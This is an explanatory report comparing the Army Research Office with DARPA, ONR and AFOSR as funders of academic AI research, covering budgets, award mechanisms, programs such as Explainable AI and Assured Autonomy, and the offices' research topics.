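# The Army Research Office compared with DARPA, ONR and AFOSR as funders of academic AI

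## The four offices and their budgets

The Army Research Office (ARO) is the part of the United States Army that funds basic research, including research on artificial intelligence, by scientists outside the government, most of them at universities. Three other military organizations also fund a good deal of academic AI: the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The four differ considerably in size, in whom they answer to and, less visibly, in how much of the money passing through them they control. They can still seem interchangeable to a professor looking for money, and one laboratory may hold awards from several of them.

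The Army Research Office (ARO) dates its founding to 1951, when it was called the Office of Ordnance Research and belonged to the branch of the Army responsible for weapons and ammunition. According to the encyclopedia article *Army Research Office*, it left that branch in January 1961 and in July became responsible for all the basic research the Army funded outside its own laboratories. ARO is now in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, and is part of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which belongs to the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command. In its record of fiscal 2018, the Army Research Office (2019) described the military applications of its work as "often 20-30 years away".

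Congress created ONR in 1946, before the Air Force or the National Science Foundation existed. It belongs to the Department of the Navy and also serves the Marine Corps. Its remit is wider than ARO's because it supports work from basic research through to prototypes and includes the Naval Research Laboratory, a large in-house institution.

AFOSR dates from the early 1950s and manages basic research for the Air Force and now the Space Force. Its parent, the Air Force Research Laboratory, reorganized in April 2026. The laboratory's *AFRL redesigns for strategic advantage* (2026) places AFOSR under a new Foundational Technology Directorate, along with the old Materials and Manufacturing Directorate and some research on human performance. AFOSR seems to have kept its identity, since the announcement describes the materials directorate, but not AFOSR, as "former", and the laboratory's leaders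 ruled out forced job cuts and site closures. It is hard to know yet whether sharing a directorate with in-house laboratories will pull AFOSR's grants toward those laboratories' needs.

Unlike the other three offices, DARPA belongs to no military service. The Eisenhower administration set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it answers to the Secretary of Defense's office through the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Its purpose is to produce large technical advances and to keep other countries from surprising the United States with theirs. It began working on computing early. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the modern internet to work that J. C. R. Licklider began there in the 1960s, when the agency was called ARPA.

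### Budget categories and types of award

The Pentagon sorts research and development money into numbered categories. Basic research, or 6.1, is done to gain knowledge without a specific product in mind. Applied research, or 6.2, applies knowledge to a recognized military need. Advanced technology development, or 6.3, builds components and prototypes and tests them in conditions close to those in the field. The numbers come from the budget's codes. In 0601102A, for example, 06 stands for research and development, 01 for basic research and the final A for the Army. A final N, F or E stands for the Navy, the Air Force or DARPA.

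Most of the research and development money goes to categories beyond 6.3, which fund weapons on their way to production. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) puts the total research and development request at $343.7 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. (Department of War is the name the Department of Defense now uses for itself.) The three science and technology categories account for $25.7 billion of that, including $2.1 billion for basic research.

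The offices usually invite ideas through a broad agency announcement (BAA), a public call that states areas of interest without prescribing a solution. For instance, the Army Research Laboratory's *Current Research Topics for DEVCOM ARL BAA For Foundational Research* (2024) lists ARO's topics and then those of the laboratory's in-house research directorate under one call.

The type of agreement a successful applicant signs depends on what the government wants from the work. With a contract, the government buys something for its own use, such as software or a study it has specified. With a grant, it supports research that serves a public purpose and largely leaves the work to the researchers. A cooperative agreement resembles a grant, except that government staff take a substantial part in the work. The Army Research Office's *Staff Research Program* (2025) describes an unusually direct form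 of participation, in which the office's own scientists do research in a university's laboratory alongside an investigator the university designates. Because this creates a conflict of interest, the office bars any program manager who does such research from official decisions about the host institution.

### What the 2027 request would change

The R-1 lists research spending line by line and goes to Congress with the President's budget. Its 2026 figures separate regular appropriations from one-time money provided by Public Law 119-21, the 2025 budget reconciliation law. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the last column compares the 2027 request with regular 2026 appropriations.

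| Basic research (6.1) | 2025 actual | 2026 regular | 2026 total | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, all lines** | 491.0 | 525.1 | 554.1 | 396.1 | −25% |
| Defense Research Sciences | 290.5 | 258.2 | 259.2 | 215.3 | −17% |
| University Research Initiatives | 75.3 | 77.2 | 105.2 | 63.1 | −18% |
| **Navy, all lines** | 600.5 | 596.5 | 604.5 | 525.4 | −12% |
| Defense Research Sciences | 487.2 | 527.6 | 535.6 | 525.4 | under −1% |
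| University Research Initiatives | 113.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 | none | −100% |
| **Air Force, all lines** | 453.6 | 407.6 | 407.6 | 387.9 | −5% |
| Defense Research Sciences | 324.8 | 307.6 | 307.6 | 296.5 | −4% |
| University Research Initiatives | 128.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91.4 | −9% |
| **DARPA, all lines** | 366.2 | 345.1 | 357.6 | 387.6 | +12% |

The Army has the deepest cut, at 25%, or 29% when compared with everything it received in 2026. The 25% figure covers more than ARO. Defense Research Sciences, the line that holds ARO's core program, falls by 17%. The rest of the reduction comes from University Research Initiatives, university and industry research centers, electronic warfare, and two small lines with no 2027 request, one of them for AI and machine learning.

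A 17% cut could still eliminate about half of ARO's new awards for that year. ARO's grants typically run for three years, so only about a third of its portfolio becomes available for new work in any year. If the core program took a proportional share of the cut and ARO kept funding its existing grants, the core program's whole share would come out of that third.

The Army's total also includes a line for basic research in electronic warfare, which had no money in 2025 and received $94.9 million in 2026. Without that line, Army basic research falls from $491.0 million in 2025 to $430.2 million in regular 2026 funding and $332.0 million in the 2027 request, a drop of about a third in two years. Some of the drop may be older work moved into the new line, but the amounts alone don't show how much.

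Almost all of the Navy's cut comes from its University Research Initiatives line, which pays for multi-university teams and laboratory equipment. That line had $68.9 million in 2026 and has no request for 2027, while Defense Research Sciences stays nearly flat. The Navy means either to stop paying for that university work or to pay for it out of Defense Research Sciences, which would mean cutting something else there.

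The Air Force's 5% cut understates its decline a little, because its 2026 appropriation was already 10% below its 2025 level. Its 2027 request is 14% below 2025, a slightly larger drop than the Navy's.

DARPA's budget is moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 its basic research was split between two lines, Defense Research Sciences ($280.0 million) and a medical line ($86.3 million). A single line called Emerging Opportunities replaces them from 2026. The 2027 request would bring DARPA's basic research to within $9 million of the Army's and level with the Air Force's, though it would still be under 8% of DARPA's $5.0 billion total. The Department of War also requested $2.1 billion in applied research for DARPA, 21% above regular 2026 appropriations, while proposing applied research cuts of 40% for the Army, 30% for the Navy and 21% for the Air Force. For a university group that can work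 in either category, the request would shift available money from the services toward DARPA.

None of this is law. The Congressional Research Service found that by the summer of 2026 Congress had passed neither the 2027 defense authorization act nor the appropriations act. The committees that had acted wanted more research money than the Pentagon did. Defense One (2026) reported proposed increases of $2.2 billion from House appropriators, $1.1 billion from the Senate Armed Services Committee and $687 million from the House Armed Services Committee, and all three added to Army and Navy research. These increases are weak evidence about basic research, because the House bill's research and development total is $221 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and most of it is for systems far past 6.3. Universities could easily receive none of the extra $2.2 billion.

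The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its 2027 bills on November 16. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes $92.0 billion above the discretionary request for areas the committee considers critical, including munitions, drones and shipbuilding, but does not list basic research among them. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A stopgap does not renew one-time reconciliation money, so the $29.0 million that the Army's basic research got that way in 2026 will not recur by default.

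The 2027 column is best read as what the administration wants, since Congress sometimes adds money for this kind of work. The U.S. Army's *Defense Research Sciences* (2018), a budget justification, records that Congress added $40 million to the line that holds ARO's core program.

### Why no line shows ARO's spending on AI

Two problems make it hard to work out ARO's AI budget by finding the AI part of the Army's basic research figure.

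Army basic research funding also pays for the Army's own scientists. The Army's 2018 budget justification for Defense Research Sciences contains 99 pages of separate projects, and ARO's core program (code BH57) is only one of them. Research on automatic target recognition, a form of machine vision, has its own project code. The money for ARO's other programs comes from the budget lines for university initiatives and university centers. The Navy's figures need the same caution, because its Defense Research Sciences line supports the Naval Research Laboratory as well as universities.

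The other difficulty is that ARO has long organized itself by discipline, like a university, and AI research spans several disciplines. In 2018 ARO had no AI division. Information processing belonged to computing sciences, "intelligent information networks" to network sciences, and probability and statistics to mathematics, while a team project on "embodied learning and control" came out of mechanical sciences. The Army Research Laboratory (ARL) has since regrouped its research around 11 competencies, but AI work is still hard to count. ARL's *ARO Year in Review 2022 highlights Army extramural research successes* (2023) includes a project that used deep learning to speed up the design of radio-frequency chips. That project could reasonably be counted as AI or as electronics, and a total for AI depends on hundreds of such choices.

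ARO's annual reviews come closest to an official total. They report year-end statistics on basic research funding by program and source, with the core program's budget separate from outside money, but they don't identify AI work. The Office of Management and Budget publishes yearly obligations for federal assistance listing 12.431, which covers the Army's basic scientific research, but these also include awards made by another Army body, the Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences. The $554.1 million for Army basic research in 2026 is therefore the most ARO could have received from the Army for such work, but a poor estimate of what it did receive.

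### Money that ARO owns and money that it administers

Even a perfect count of ARO's awards would mix money that ARO owns with money that it administers. Here, ARO owns money when it comes from the Army's budget and ARO decides what research to buy with it. ARO administers money when another organization supplies the funds and sets the purpose, and ARO helps run the competition and manages the awards. ARO clearly owns the money in its core program. Its 2018 record also describes graduate fellowships and a program for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, both of which the Secretary's office paid for, and joint efforts that used DARPA's funds.

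The Army administers some research awards that it does not fund. In February 2026, an Army contracting office in Research Triangle Park issued a call for proposals, the *Pilot Program to Increase Research Capacity at Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (W911NF26S0075), on behalf of both the Army Research Laboratory and the Secretary's research and engineering office. The R-1 lists the program's 2026 budget of $113.0 million under the Secretary, not the Army. A professor who wins one of these awards will have Army paperwork, an Army award number and quite possibly an ARO program manager, but the money will come from the Secretary's budget.

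People who work with defense grants tend to read the prefix W911NF in award numbers as "ARO", but it identifies the contracting office, which has other customers. The Army Research Institute's *Funding Opportunity Announcement for Basic Research* also has a W911NF number, and ARO is not the sponsor. The rest of an award number doesn't identify the funder either. The two digits after the prefix give the fiscal year, and the next character distinguishes a grant (1) from a cooperative agreement (2) or a contract (C).

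ARO shares control of some programs. The Army's budget covers ARO's share of the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Pentagon-wide competition for university teams, but the Secretary's office reviews and approves both the topics and the winners. At the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, ARO managed the funding in 2018 while an in-house ARL directorate supplied the technical guidance. Both can fairly be called "ARO-funded," as long as readers don't take that to mean ARO alone chose the work.

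Acknowledgements in research papers add to the confusion. Authors generally copy the wording that their award documents require, so they may thank the Army Research Office for a W911NF grant that was funded with DARPA's money or the Secretary's. Anyone who counts these acknowledgements will overstate ARO's budget, and may count the same dollars twice when the authors also thank DARPA. They can also overlook ARO's role, since authors may credit only DARPA even when an ARO program manager helped pick the team and followed the work for years. The government's public spending database is a better test because it lists the agency that made an award separately from the agency that funded it, and shows which account the money came from: 2040 for Army research, 0400 for DARPA and the Secretary. Even so, the database can't show how a paper's funding was divided, and authors who thank five sponsors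 almost never say how much of the work each one paid for.

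## Open calls for grants and DARPA's fixed-term programs

Professors seeking money from ARO's core program propose their own research ideas. DARPA usually sets the problem and a deadline for proposals, and funds the work as part of an effort with a planned end. Both publish their invitations as broad agency announcements, so professors can't tell from the document's name which arrangement applies.

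### From a first conversation to an ARO grant

The Army Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement for Foundational Research* (2022) covers ARO's topics and runs until November 20, 2027. The laboratory lists its topics on a website and tells applicants to treat them as suggestions. Each topic has a named contact, who at ARO is normally a program manager, the official who shapes a research portfolio, recommends awards and follows the funded work.

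ARO strongly encourages applicants to talk to the relevant program manager before writing anything. Applicants can then send a white paper, a short outline of the idea, and the program manager tells them whether ARO encourages a full proposal. The reply depends partly on whether money is available, so a discouraging one doesn't necessarily mean the science is weak. The white paper is optional, and ARO accepts full proposals at any time.

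ARO staff first check a full proposal for scientific merit, possible value to the Army and the likelihood of funding. They can reject it without sending it to outside reviewers. Otherwise, experts from inside and outside the government judge its scientific merit, its potential contribution to the Army's mission and the qualifications of the people involved. They recommend whether to select it based on these criteria, without comparing it with other proposals. When ARO has more recommended proposals than money, the program manager presumably has considerable room to choose among them.

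The Army then checks the costs and, for grants and cooperative agreements, assesses the senior researchers' foreign ties. It looks at foreign talent programs, links to organizations on US restricted lists, foreign funding, and work with institutions from countries it considers strategic competitors. Citizenship is not a factor. A moderate risk rating typically brings conditions, such as reporting all international travel in advance, and a high one typically requires the applicant to offer a plan to reduce the risk. Only a grants officer or a contracting official, not the program manager, can commit the government's money.

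ARO makes most of its awards in a few standard forms:

| Award | For whom | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-investigator | One professor with one or two graduate students or a postdoc | Depends on the project | 3 years |
| Short-term innovative research | Researchers testing a new idea | Up to $60,000 | 9 months |
| Early career | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents with under five years on the tenure track | Up to $120,000 a year | 3 years |
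| Presidential early career | Researchers whom ARO's program managers nominate | Up to $200,000 a year | Up to 5 years |

The single-investigator award is the most common. The short-term award lets ARO find out cheaply whether an idea deserves three years of funding, but it can't pay for capital equipment. ARO also helps pay for laboratory instruments, conferences and student internships.

These terms come from the call's third amendment, issued in 2024. The Army Research Laboratory posted a fourth amendment on January 8, 2025, so applicants should check its amounts before drawing up a budget.

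### How ONR and AFOSR differ

ONR and AFOSR choose work much as ARO does. They publish long-running calls, encourage white papers and expect researchers to talk to a program officer (their term for a program manager) before applying. The clearest difference is the size of their awards to young faculty. In recent rounds, a typical ONR Young Investigator award was about $750,000 over three years and an AFOSR one about $450,000, compared with ARO's ceiling of $360,000. ONR and AFOSR run periodic competitions with deadlines for these awards, while ARO accepts early-career proposals all year.

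In 2026 ONR also began involving professors in selection. UT News' *2 UT Faculty Selected for Inaugural Cohort of Navy Research Fellows* (2026) describes the first 12 fellows, academics who will spend a year reviewing proposals, commenting on current projects and suggesting new research topics. One of them, the roboticist Joydeep Biswas, will study what evidence the Navy needs before it trusts an autonomous system. The fellowship should give program officers fresher technical advice. It also gives a few professors influence over topics for which they or their colleagues may later want funding, which makes it important how strictly ONR handles conflicts of interest.

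### How a DARPA program works

DARPA hires its program managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. A manager persuades the agency's leaders to pursue a technical goal, writes a call around it and chooses several teams. Some teams compete on the same task, and others supply pieces that the rest need. The program runs in phases, with tests along the way, and then ends. A long program can outlast the manager who started it.

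DARPA's awards are much larger than ARO's. For Intrinsic Cognitive Security, a program on protecting users of mixed-reality headsets, DARPA expected to pay each main team $8 million to $10 million. The low end is about 22 times the maximum ARO early-career award.

### Explainable AI

DARPA issued its call for the Explainable AI program (XAI) on August 10, 2016, with full proposals due by November 1. The most accurate machine-learning systems, especially deep neural networks, were also the hardest to understand. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency wanted systems that stayed accurate and helped users understand individual decisions and judge when to trust the systems. The intended user might be an intelligence analyst deciding which alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give a drone.

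DARPA would not fund related subjects, such as modeling users' beliefs, "for the sake of that research alone." It also ruled out grants, so a university had to take a contract, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction" (a flexible agreement outside the usual contract rules). Teams had to send DARPA monthly reports on progress and spending, host at least one site visit a year, and deliver their source code.

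The program had two technical areas. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), count 11 teams in the first, seven led by universities. Each team built a learning system and an interface to explain it. Some altered deep networks to learn more understandable features, some used models with a simpler or causal structure, and others treated a finished model as a black box and fitted a readable approximation to its behavior. In the second area, a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

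Work began in May 2017 on a four-year schedule. The teams were to test their systems on their own problems for the first 18 months, then on common problems set by the evaluator for the next 30. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator had both helped to choose. Sharing the choice probably suited the technology better, but it must have made the teams harder to compare.

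The experiments had four conditions. In three, people did a task with an explainable system that gave full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, the system was a standard one that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none shows the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system without explanations to the standard one shows whether making a model explainable reduced its performance. The evaluators wanted to know whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behavior, did the task better and trusted the system when they should.

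About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, and they preferred systems that explained their decisions. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation, even a wrong one, raises satisfaction when the alternative is no explanation. The preference is therefore weaker evidence for the explanations' value than it appears, and task performance is a better test.

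One team's results show how hard that test was to pass. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes work by the company Charles River Analytics with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. The team trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the team couldn't get sensible explanations of its moves. They suspected their explanation software until they removed some enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, and the agent's score collapsed. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general strategy to explain.

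The team then compared training methods by training agents on 10,000 versions of CoinRun, a game that can generate many versions of itself. An agent trained with PPO, which directly learns a policy for acting, handled 90% of new versions, compared with 80% for one trained with DQN, the method used for the Amidar agent.

Their last study used a small custom game in StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing the team's explanations, players understood the helper better and scored better with it, while the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. This is evidence that explanations can help, although the team was testing its own system on a game simplified for the purpose. An earlier, more complex version had not worked because nobody could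 explain the AI's behavior to a novice in about an hour.

DARPA paid for a public collection of software from its Explainable AI (XAI) program, called the Explainable AI Toolkit. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the toolkit's later use in a testing program run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Kitware, which develops the toolkit, now concentrates on saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. These methods are useful to people who test vision systems, but they provide much less than DARPA set out to give its analyst in 2016. The wider field also did not adopt XAI's practice of testing on people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that work on explainable AI often lacks this kind of validation.

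### Assured Autonomy and its successors

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, three months after XAI's teams started. Assurance is evidence that a system will behave within stated limits. Engineers traditionally gather this evidence before a machine goes into service and assume the machine won't change afterward, but that assumption fails for a system that keeps learning. *Assured Autonomy* sets the goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change.

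The teams developed ways to analyze a system before use, monitors to catch it leaving the conditions they had analyzed, and methods for assembling the evidence into a safety argument. DARPA paired them with organizations that had vehicles to test on. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first 18-month phase:

- **In the air:** The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small aircraft taxiing along an airfield. Their software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When someone obscured the camera, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.
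- **On land:** HRL Laboratories worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL used computer-checked proofs and a monitor that measured how far the vehicle strayed from its mathematical model. The vehicle's task was to follow a planned path and avoid obstacles.
- **Underwater:** Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map.

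These demonstrations are impressive but weak evidence of reliability, because DARPA picked them as the program's best examples and gave no failure rates or numbers of trials. Sandeep Neema, then the program manager, said the technology needed important further work before real use. By May 2022, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, listed William Martin as the program's leader instead in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). The program's most visible surviving work is on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), where engineers can try its verification and monitoring software.

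In 2022 DARPA opened Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. DARPA again offered contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions, but no grants. AI Quantified, which began in 2025, aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. SABER, also from 2025, tests battlefield AI by attacking it. In 2026 DARPA added CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning to make AI systems easier to verify.

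### One problem under both models

A professor might want to know whether she can prove limits on the behavior of a neural network that steers a vehicle over terrain unlike any in its training data. She could propose this research to ARO, or could have proposed it to DARPA's Assured Autonomy program before it ended.

| | ARO single-investigator grant | Part of Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The professor, after talking with a program manager | DARPA, with room for her choice of method |
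| What the money buys | Her time and one or two students or a postdoc | A team, software engineering and tests with a vehicle partner |
| What counts as success | A new theorem or method, even for a toy network | A method that works on the partner's vehicle |
| Who can stop the work | ARO, most easily by declining to fund the next grant | DARPA, by ending a contract or cutting a team between phases |

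A researcher with an ARO grant could discover in the second year that her question was badly posed and work on a better one. ARO would probably count that as progress. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Boeing or the Army's vehicle center would have been waiting for something to install. But she would also have learned things she couldn't learn from theoretical work alone, such as how well her method works with a dirty camera.

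DARPA does not always use phases to eliminate teams. It asked XAI's applicants to propose a single four-year effort, so the change of phase mainly affected how the evaluator tested their work. ARO supervises its grants lightly, but federal grant rules can allow it to end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities.

The costs of whole programs are harder to compare because DARPA budgets by project, and a project can contain several programs. Its budget document *Information & Communications Technology* shows spending on one project, for AI and human-machine symbiosis, growing from $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 to a requested $161.2 million in 2020. Those totals don't show how much XAI or Assured Autonomy cost, but they give a sense of how much DARPA was spending on this kind of research.

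### Awards that blur the line

DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which ran XAI, also issues an open call for ideas that its programs don't cover. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023) gave researchers a year to send proposals, and the office issued another call in November 2025. Applicants can propose their own questions, much as they would to ARO, but they still have to interest a program manager whose job is to produce large advances quickly. An idea that does well may lead to a new program.

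DARPA's Young Faculty Award looks even more like an ARO grant. It gives a single early-career professor up to about $500,000 over two years, with a chance of a third year's funding, and assigns a program manager as a mentor. However, DARPA chooses the list of topics, and the award is partly meant to introduce promising researchers to the agency.

ARO's Trusted Partner Program will let the Army order research from a preselected pool of institutions instead of running a new open competition each time. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026) announced the plan in May. ARO will choose universities, nonprofit institutes and federally funded research centers for the pool and sign a standing five-year contract with each, which may be extended for another five years. The work can be classified as secret or top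 secret and can range from basic discovery to advanced technology development. Information sciences is one of the six core fields, and applied AI is among the areas that cut across them.

Here the Army sets the question, buys the work under contract and may restrict publication, unlike in a typical ARO grant. The pool also differs from a DARPA program because it has no shared technical goal, common test or deadline for solving a problem. The type of agreement is therefore a poor guide to the funding model. Better guides are who chose the question and whether the work has to pass a test designed by someone else.

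### The case for each model

Supporters of open calls argue that researchers usually know better than officials which questions are ready to be answered. A small grant also lets ARO back an odd idea without committing much money. Critics usually reply that scattered grants leave nobody responsible for combining the results. A professor with two students can't run tests on a taxiing aircraft, and if ten such professors each prove something about a different toy system, the Army may be no closer to trusting a vehicle.

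DARPA's model can supply the missing organization by putting psychologists, programmers and vehicle engineers to work on one problem and making them test the result. But DARPA has to choose the problem years ahead. XAI's call concentrated on classifying data and on agents trained by trial and error, and by the time the program ended in 2021, large language models had begun to change what people needed explained. Teams can still learn things their sponsor never asked about. Druce and colleagues, for example, discovered that an agent was memorizing when their explanations of it failed. The obligation to explain the agent to somebody probably led to that discovery.

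Both models rely heavily on individual program managers' judgment. A manager can fund an unusual proposal that a committee would reject over one hostile review, but can also favor researchers they already know, especially when the process begins with a private conversation. ARO's outside reviewers and XAI's independent evaluator limit this favoritism somewhat, but reviewers see only the proposals that reach them, and an evaluator starts work after DARPA has chosen the teams.

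The best quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E, which the Energy Department modeled on DARPA. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its program directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Program directors' discretion therefore seems to change what gets funded, and in the direction its defenders hope. It is harder to tell whether it produces better science, because nobody has randomly assigned similar AI projects to ARO grants and DARPA programs, and each side cites famous successes without counting the failures.

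## The AI topics that ARO, ONR and AFOSR fund

Program managers use much of their judgment before any proposal arrives, when they choose which topics to publish. These topics are a good guide to what ARO, ONR and AFOSR hope to get from academic AI, although an office may never receive a proposal on a given topic that is good enough to fund. The three offices share more interests than their separate calls suggest.

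### AI on ARO's list

The Army Research Laboratory (DEVCOM ARL, 2024) lists 35 ARO topics, ranging from learning-enabled machines to wireless networks. About seven are mainly on AI. In many others, AI is a tool for other work, such as designing materials, and a few concern hardware to run AI on. ARO can revise the topics at any time, but some stay in place for more than one call. The topic on learning-enabled machines, for example, was already on the list that the laboratory issued in October 2023.

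The broadest topic is Advanced Learning-Enabled Intelligent Cyber Physical Systems, which MaryAnne Fields manages at ARO. A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. ARO says that these machines mostly work on short missions in restricted settings, and that the Army needs them for long missions where they will encounter unfamiliar things.

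A robot on a long mission would have to keep learning without forgetting what it already knew, and without letting an enemy corrupt its learning with misleading input. ARO doubts that end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor readings directly into actions, suits most battlefields. It would rather see a robot learn a library of simple actions and combine them. To combine them, the robot has to know what must be true before each action and what will be true afterward. For example, a robot that can push doors and drive through doorways has to work out that it must push the door before driving through, and that it needs a different action if the door opens toward it.

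The robot would also have to account for risk when planning, and decide what to remember before it is clear what it will need. It might have to work with people or machines it had never worked with before, which might have learned by different methods and be pursuing different rewards. ARO calls this ad hoc teamwork, and is also interested in robots that learn from human actions not meant as signals.

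The "assured operations" part of Fields's topic is close to DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, but ARO wants theory, while DARPA wanted a demonstration on a taxiing aircraft. Researchers would study how gradual wear or sudden failure in one component changes the behavior of the whole machine. They would then write specifications that engineers could use to train and test each component separately.

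John Hyatt's topic, Information Processing and Fusion, covers drawing conclusions from many kinds of sensors at once. ARO wants provable guarantees, for instance about how well a system recognizes objects, and ways to trace a conclusion back to its raw data. It also wants sensing systems that accept a question together with a required level of confidence. For example, if a drone couldn't determine with enough confidence whether a bridge was intact, it would go back for a better angle or call on another sensor.

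Robert St. Amant's Knowledge Systems topic ranges from game theory that allows for human biases to software that extracts information from reports and email. Its most distinctive part treats AI as a software engineering problem. Programmers can build a large program from small pieces because each piece comes with stated assumptions and guarantees, but AI components lack specifications that good. ARO also asks how far researchers can formalize the earlier step in which a person turns a vague need into a problem AI can solve and chooses how to score the answer.

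Under Paul Yu's Information Assurance topic, ARO wants machines that can repair themselves and adapt after an attack, with evidence that the automatic response is safe and correct. Few current testing techniques help once an enemy has compromised a system in use.

Three more topics come from mechanics, mathematics and control theory. In the most contrarian, Dean Culver's Complex Dynamics and Systems, ARO wants a theory of control and learning that draws on statistical physics, with learning methods that are "not mere variations of artificial neural networks and deep learning." Robert Martin's Modeling of Complex Systems includes the basic question of why anyone should expect a neural network with enough parameters to memorize its training data to work on new data. Derya Cansever's Multi-Agent Network Control includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for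 groups of machines that may each have different information. ARO objects that current methods learn too slowly and often lack rich enough data.

Culver's condition is a bet against neural networks, the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI, and it looks unlikely to succeed. But companies already spend heavily on neural networks, so another small grant would add little. ARO is also one of the few funders that can wait decades for an alternative.

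### The competition all three offices share

ONR and AFOSR also have standing AI programs. ONR's programs cover machine learning, autonomy and human-machine teaming, and the fields in its *2026 Young Investigators* include robotics and "decision superiority." AFOSR's programs cover machine intelligence, information fusion, and trust and influence. These broad headings are hard to compare with ARO's detailed descriptions. MURI, the Pentagon-wide competition for university teams, allows a fairer comparison because all three offices write topics for the same call under nearly the same rules.

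The fiscal 2026 call, the Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* (2025), offered each team up to $1.5 million a year for five years. Most topics had a suggested limit of about six funded professors. Only US universities could receive the money. Companies and government laboratories could join the research but had to find other funding.

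Researchers submitted 451 white papers. Expert reviewers narrowed these to 74 full proposals, and 20 teams at 57 institutions won $150 million, an average of $7.5 million per team, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). About one in 23 white papers and more than one in four full proposals led to an award. The department announced the awards on October 29, 2026, six months after the grants were due to start and almost 18 months after the white papers were due.

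The total was $20 million below the call's estimate and also below the $185 million for 26 teams in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards*. The average award has grown slightly since then, but by less than inflation.

Six of the 22 topics in the 2026 call are about AI, if building optical hardware for it counts:

| Office | Topic | What the office wants |
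|---|---|---|
| ARO | Ontology engineering for machine learning | A common vocabulary that lets different sensors and models share what they learn |
| ARO | Optimized photonic inference | Tiny optical structures that help with tasks such as classifying images |
| ONR | Evaluation and monitoring of large generative AI | Quick, reliable tests for any trained model, and ways to keep watching it |
| ONR | Brain-inspired models for robots | Robots that do long tasks by sight and touch and recover from failed steps |
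| ONR | Autonomous skilled performance | Machines with physical skills, based on a study of skilled adults |
| AFOSR | Ethical constructs and adaptive learning systems | Mathematics for building ethical rules into machines that learn and work with people |

Three of ONR's nine topics, two of ARO's eight and one of AFOSR's five were about AI. These differences are too small to rank the offices by their interest in AI. There were only 20 awards for the 22 topics, so at least two topics went unfunded, and more did if any topic had several winners.

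ARO's ontology topic addresses the limits of federated learning, in which a central computer sends a model to many devices, each device adjusts the model using its own data, and the center merges the adjustments. Federated learning takes a lot of bandwidth and computing power, and it assumes that all the devices collect similar data, which a radar and a camera do not. ARO wants devices to share an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and the relations between them. A radar could then send a camera a compact statement about a moving truck, which the camera could use without translating one kind of sensor data into the other.

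ONR's two robotics topics both start from human abilities. For its brain-inspired models, ONR suggests borrowing from the brain's circuits and the waves of activity that travel across the cortex. It reports that model networks with such waves learn 100 times faster and remember inputs 100 times longer. These gains on model problems may be much smaller in a robot that has to assemble something.

The topic on skilled performance addresses a different obstacle. Experts can't fully explain what they do, because practice has made the steps automatic. ONR proposes to work out which cues an expert is using by combining detailed recordings of the surroundings with brain signals that show when a sight or sound surprises the expert. As an example of how far machines had to go, ONR noted that in early 2025 they still struggled to build complex models from construction toys meant for children aged seven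 to twelve.

### Service needs and managers' tastes

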